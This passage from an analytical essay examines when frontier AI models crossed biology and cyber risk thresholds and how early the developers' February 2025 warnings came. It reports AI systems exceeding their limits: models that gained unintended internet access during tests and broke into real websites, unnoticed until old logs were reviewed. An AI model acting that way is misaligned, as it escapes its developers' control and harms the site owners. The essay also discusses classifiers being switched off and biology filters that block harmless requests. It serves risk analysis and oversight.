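The company has since reworded the definition. The CB-2 threshold now covers only models that can substitute for scarce human expertise, as the blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document. The blogger argued that developers should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count, because otherwise a commitment made in advance means little. The counterargument is that honouring a badly worded threshold would put strict safeguards on models that pose no unusual danger. Changing the wording also changes the crossing date, even for existing models.

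People also measure AI's help in different ways. Anthropic used a ratio in its planning trial, while METR gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that would matter for policy. Raising someone's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% is a 5x uplift but a rise of only 0.4 points, while raising it from 20% to 40% is a 2x uplift but a rise of 20 points. In the Active Site trial, where the success rate without AI was 6.6%, a 15-point rise would have been an uplift of about 3.3x. Thezvi is less worried by a 1.42x uplift than by AI letting people do things they could not do at all without it, which neither measure captures well.

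The forecasters predicted that if researchers repeated the trial and found a 5x uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This suggests one way to set a threshold, but it depends on the forecasters' judgement, and they had overestimated the effect of AI in the original trial.

Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, Anthropic measured success against what people could do with 2023 tools, while OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline. Active Site's control group had the 2025 internet but no AI. People could already use chatbots in 2023, so Active Site might have measured less uplift against Anthropic's baseline.

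Even with an agreed number and baseline, the date would depend on who uses the model and how well. An unchanged model might cross the threshold months after its release, once people had better tools or more practice. A threshold for trained biologists might also be crossed on a different date from one for undergraduates.

Results from written tests and laboratory work differ partly because the two involve different difficulties. In the Active Site trial, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better at showing how to handle equipment. Experts disagree about how much a lack of such practical skill holds novices back. More than half of the people without AI succeeded at growing cells, which was expected to depend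 on that skill.

### Why cyber may be easier to date

Cyber thresholds mostly concern actions on computers, where an attack either works or fails. OpenAI's High level covers models that can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. When someone uses AI to find a serious flaw in widely used software, its maintainers can confirm the flaw and release a fix. That leaves a public date and a flaw that other researchers can examine.

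Such a case gives the latest possible date for the crossing. A developer can then look for the earliest possible date by testing its older models on an unpatched copy of the software. If a model from June finds and exploits the flaw without expert help, and a model from March fails in a hundred well-supported attempts, the crossing probably falls between March and June. The flaw should have become public after both models were trained, so that neither could have read about it. These tests would take hours or days, compared with eight weeks for Active Site's laboratory work, and researchers could repeat them whenever better tools came out.

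Records of real misuse give a rougher date range. Anthropic (2026) reported on notable cases it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. According to the news outlet WDBO, the company said that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills and that lone individuals can create threats that would not have been possible even a year earlier. Taken literally, this puts the crossing for low-skilled attackers between about September 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's February 2026 designation falls within that period.

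The range of about a year is no narrower than the one for biology, but its end date is based on what people did, while the end date for biology is a precaution. The cases did not involve Anthropic's strongest models, except for one in which someone was copying a model's abilities, so a more capable system might have crossed the threshold earlier. Anthropic selected the most notable cases and could include only those it had caught.

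Computer logs can also help to date an event long after it happened. Anthropic's models gained unintended internet access during some tests and broke into real websites in three incidents. According to thezvi, the company noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review its old records.

Logs are much less useful for biology, because a conversation does not show whether the advice in it would have worked in a laboratory. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic could search those exchanges for dangerous questions, but not determine from them whether the answers would have worked.

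Working out when a model crossed a cyber threshold still takes judgement. Someone has to decide how well protected a target must be, and how much a human operator can help before the attack no longer counts as automated. Finding one flaw is also easier than carrying out a whole attack. A developer that has kept its old models could settle these definitions now and rerun the tests, but none of the three companies appears to have published a crossing date worked out this way.

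## How lead time changes with the assumed crossing date

Any score for the February 2025 warnings rests on an assumed crossing date. Four assumptions cover most of the plausible range:

- A model crossed by the end of 2024.
- Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent crossed on the days their developers designated them, 22 May and 17 July 2025.
- A model released in February 2026 crossed.
- No model had crossed by 5 December 2026.

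Depending on the assumed crossing date, the same two warnings came about two months late, three to five months early, almost a year early, or more than 21 months early.

### Why each date is arguable

The case for an early crossing is that the companies put too much weight on hands-on laboratory skill. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments that treat such skill as a barrier may create a false sense of security (*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, 2025). They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. If they are right, written tests are a better guide than laboratory trials. A Claude model had beaten the average expert on one written test by February 2025. The end of 2024 is still only a guess at the earliest crossing date.

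The designation dates come from the companies, which said only that they could not rule out a crossing. The February 2026 date fits Anthropic's written tests, because its models had by then met the cut-offs on both the long virology tasks and LAB-Bench. *AI and biological risk* forecasts that AI would be able to support novices with biological weapons in late 2025. That date would make the lead time roughly 7 to 10 months.

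The assumption that no model has crossed draws on the weak results of laboratory trials and the companies' cautious wording. In the summary of its September 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. Later in the card, it wrote that this is difficult to say "with full confidence" and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having these capabilities.

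OpenAI's wording varies too. Its *GPT-5* system card reports no definitive evidence of a crossing, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) still describes the company as "treating" its main models as High. But the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card, for a model specialised in biology, reports that the test results "met our threshold for High capability". If that counts as a crossing, the last assumption is already false for OpenAI.

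### The warnings in all four units

Each cell gives the Anthropic figure, then the OpenAI figure, counted from the companies' warnings of 24 and 25 February 2025 respectively. The February 2026 figures use Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card Anthropic was correcting by 6 February, and GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February.

| Assumed crossing | Lead time (months) | New releases | Effective compute (trend only) | Safeguard margin (months) |
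|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | −1.8 / −1.8, or lower | −1 / −1, or lower | 0.7x / 0.7x, or lower | −4.7 or lower / cannot be filled |
| On the designation dates | 2.9 / 4.7 | 1 / at least 4 | 1.7x / 2.5x | 0 / at least 0 |
| February 2026 | 11.4 / 11.3 | At least 5 / at least 9 | 9x / 9x | 8.5 / at least 6.7 |
| Not by 5 December 2026 | More than 21 / more than 21 | More than 10 / more than 10 | About 60x / about 60x, or higher | More than 18 / more than 16 |

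The effective-compute figures again assume growth of 10x a year and are not measurements. For a crossing in February 2026, the lead would be 1.9x if growth was 2x a year and about 41x if it was 50x a year.

OpenAI's safeguard margin for a 2024 crossing can't be calculated because only the latest possible dates are known. The model crossed by December 2024 and the safeguards were ready by 17 July 2025, so the actual gap could be longer or shorter than the 6.5 months between those dates.

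### What holds and what flips

Dating OpenAI's warning from its post of 18 June 2025, which Fortune (2025) reported the next day, shortens the lead time by 3.7 months under every assumed crossing date. The lead times become −5.6, 1.0, 7.6 and more than 17 months, so no warning changes from early to late.

Anthropic's early start on safeguards also brought them forward by the same amount whatever crossing date is assumed. If we count only the 7.2 months from its detailed plan to activation, that amount is 4.3 months.

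The comparison between the companies is not reliable because it depends on the assumed crossing date. OpenAI's February warning gives 1.8 months more lead time than Anthropic's only if each threshold was crossed on the day of the designation, because OpenAI designated its model later. Under the other assumptions, the two lead times differ by about a day.

Whether the warning was long enough to build safeguards from scratch also depends on the assumed crossing date. A crossing in February 2026 would have left enough time for the 7.2-month build. The warning would have covered the full 20.1 months that Anthropic spent only if no model crossed before late October 2026.

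Whether the safeguards arrived in time also depends on the assumed crossing date. They were at least 4.7 months late if a 2024 model crossed, on time if Opus 4 was the first to cross, and 8.5 months early if Opus 4.6 was. The figure for a 2024 crossing understates the delay because it covers only Anthropic's strongest model. In February 2026, Anthropic still offered Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 under the basic ASL-2 protections. If a weaker model crossed in 2024, these two very probably crossed as well, and people could use a dangerous model without the stronger filters for more than a year.

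The date the safeguards were ready is also open to dispute. Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms until April 2026, and The Next Web reported that many of the vendors supplying the workers could not have screened out even the least skilled attackers the threshold covers. If the safeguards count as ready only once the classifiers ran on those platforms, the margin falls to about −11 months for a crossing in May 2025 and about −2 months for one in February 2026. Only the assumption of no crossing by December 2026 still puts the safeguards early, by more than seven months.

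Anthropic later reviewed the traffic and read the 62 high-risk transcripts that it could not attribute to its own teams or to deliberate testing. It found no clearly concerning misuse but still raised its rating of the February 2026 risk from "very low" to "low".

### Lead time as a range

If the evidence shows only that the crossing happened between dates *a* and *b*, and the warning came on date *W*, the lead time is between *a* − *W* and *b* − *W*. This range is always *b* − *a* wide. Choosing a different warning date shifts the range, but only better evidence about the crossing date can narrow it.

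The lead time for Anthropic's warning ranges from −1.8 months to more than 21 months, depending on the assumed crossing date. It is best reported as a range. The midpoint would be a little under 10 months, but no evidence favors that value, and the upper end will keep rising as long as people can argue that no model has crossed the threshold.

If the warning date is also uncertain, the range widens, running from *a* minus the latest possible warning date to *b* minus the earliest. For OpenAI, counting both the February and June statements as possible warnings gives a range from −5.6 months to more than 21 months.

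Both ends of the range are uncertain. The end of 2024 is only a convenient cutoff, and an earlier crossing would be hard to rule out if tests can miss an existing danger, as Bova and colleagues assume.

The upper end has a different problem. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 essay, argues that a developer can conclude that a model hasn't crossed a biology threshold by pointing to one missing or uncertain step, but needs evidence about nearly the whole process of making a weapon to conclude that it has. The developer can't ethically test that process. Even an honest developer will therefore tend to report crossings late or not at all, which makes the lead time of past warnings look longer than it was.

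Assigning a probability to each assumption about the crossing date gives the chance of each lead time. For example, if a crossing by the end of 2024 has a 10% probability and each of the other three assumptions has 30%, there is a 10% chance that the February warnings came late and a 60% chance that they left at least 7.2 months. The 10% and 30% are invented, but anyone who says flatly that the warnings were early or late is also relying on assumed probabilities.

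### The cost of a late warning and of an early one

When a warning comes late, people can use a dangerous model before the protections are in place. Some are already trying to use AI for weapons work. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks reviewed Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) before its release. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called its findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models. These cases are weak evidence of when a model could first help a novice, since state programmes have experts, but they show that some people would use a dangerous model before it was protected.

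An early warning costs money and gets in the way of legitimate work. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said the classifiers added moderate computing costs and might occasionally block harmless requests. Researchers who need the blocked answers have to be manually vetted for an exemption. By February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions. A few hundred other users had them, not counting cleared users of Anthropic's government product. A small laboratory is probably less likely than a large company to get through that process.

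The restrictions became broader in 2026. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for new kinds of weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It limited access to some biology skills anyway. thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions gets the user switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

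Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest what people could lose under such limits. Teams of biologists and AI specialists worked with the model to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model. Vetted researchers can still get a version with looser biology limits, so the loss falls mostly on people who don't apply or don't qualify.

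An early warning may also make people take the next one less seriously. A health agency that spent money on preparations in 2025 and then saw no attack involving AI can't tell whether the warning was premature, the safeguards worked, or nobody tried. Anthropic has never settled whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold, so it has not publicly confirmed or corrected the warning.

### Whether to act on the worst case

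The worst case in the table is that a model crossed by the end of 2024. The argument for acting as if that were true is that a pandemic would cost far more than a set of filters. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. If an unguarded model that has crossed the threshold adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a similar disaster, the expected loss is $1.6 billion a year. If there is only a 10% chance that the model has crossed, the expected loss is still $160 million a year, so filters that remove all of the extra risk are worth buying if they cost less than that per year.

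A developer can also lift a filter imposed too early, but nobody can recall a published pathogen recipe or a stolen model. Anthropic adds that there may be few early signs of a biological attack, which leaves little chance to correct a mistake in time.

However, the arithmetic depends on a probability that nobody has measured. If the extra chance of a disaster is 1 in 1 million instead of 1 in 10,000, the break-even price falls to $1.6 million a year. When the possible harm is this large, a small change in the assumed probability can determine whether almost any restriction is justified or almost none is.

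If the worst case were true, the February warnings came after the crossing, and no response to them could have been in time. A developer that always acts on the worst case has to treat its models as dangerous before any test gives a warning, so its early-warning tests no longer affect what it does. A 2024 crossing would also mean that downloadable models had probably caught up during 2025. Filters on Claude and ChatGPT would then do much less good than screening DNA orders or preparing vaccines, so taking the worst case seriously would mean moving money out of AI companies' safeguards.

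The size of the response probably matters more than which case it follows. Narrow filters and better security impose little burden, so a small chance that a model has crossed the threshold is enough to justify them, and a developer can drop the filters later. Broad blocks on ordinary biology, or a long pause in releases, are far more disruptive and need stronger evidence. The essay on intermediate warning levels suggests that developers tie smaller protective steps to results they can measure, such as how much time a model saves people in a trial or how often a human has to correct it.

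### Data that would narrow the range

Developers could start by retesting the older models they still have with today's tools and prompting. If a 2024 model still fell well short, the lower end of the range would move almost five months later, from December 2024 to about May 2025. If Opus 4 also fell short, the lower end would move to the date of the first later model that passed.

The retest would have to use the same version of each test for every model. Anthropic recently updated its copy of the Virology Capabilities Test, and the order of two models reversed. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful.

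Testers would also need to try different amounts of computing power. In its review of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR estimated that people attempting a biology design task had two to ten times the resources the model got. It recommended showing how the score changes when the model gets more resources.

No developer seems to have published such a retest of its 2024 models. The nearest work in 2026 comes from outside the companies:

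- Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, compared generations of models for RAND using item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. Many questions no longer told the models apart, but recent gains were concentrated in hard tasks thought to matter for real-world risk.
- SecureBio tested two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, with the biology filters on OpenAI's interface switched off, and compared them with other leading models, including downloadable ones.

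Both show how models differ when they work alone. Estimating a crossing date from those differences would still require knowing how a model's scores relate to how much it helps a novice.

Cut-offs fixed in advance would stop developers from deciding what a result means after seeing it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises Google DeepMind for not saying what its cyber thresholds were or what would change its mind. Anthropic publishes cut-offs for its biology tests. Mythos 5.1 exceeded those for the long virology tasks and the Virology Capabilities Test. On a third test, about getting past the screening of DNA orders, the model met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, far from the level of concern. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that the score predicts a working virus. It had not published a rule for combining the results that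 would have given a yes or a no, and it concluded that the model "may" have crossed CB-1.

Researchers can do this even in a complicated study. Hong and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they learned which participants had used AI, and they had independent judges decide who had succeeded.

Trials on both the warning model and the designated model would show how much changed between the two. Anthropic's planning trial is the only published example for these warnings, and repeating it on Opus 4.6 would have tested the February 2026 assumption. If about 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a laboratory trial would need around 320 people in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling. A trial with a control group and two model groups would need about 950 people, compared with 153 in the Active Site trial, and would cost about $12 million at that trial's cost per person.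 Measuring something more common than finishing all the core tasks, such as the time people take to grow cells, would make the trial much smaller.

The easiest missing number for Anthropic to supply is the effective-compute gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4. In its planning trial, uplift rose from 1.53x for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.53x for Opus 4, against a cut-off of 2.8x. If uplift rises by the same amount with each doubling of effective compute, the cut-off is 1.27 times as many doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Opus 4 is. The February warning would then have given a lead of about 2x in effective compute if the gap between the models was 1.7x, or about 12x if the gap was 7x. Anthropic could show which is closer by publishing the ratio between the models, without revealing how much compute it used for either.
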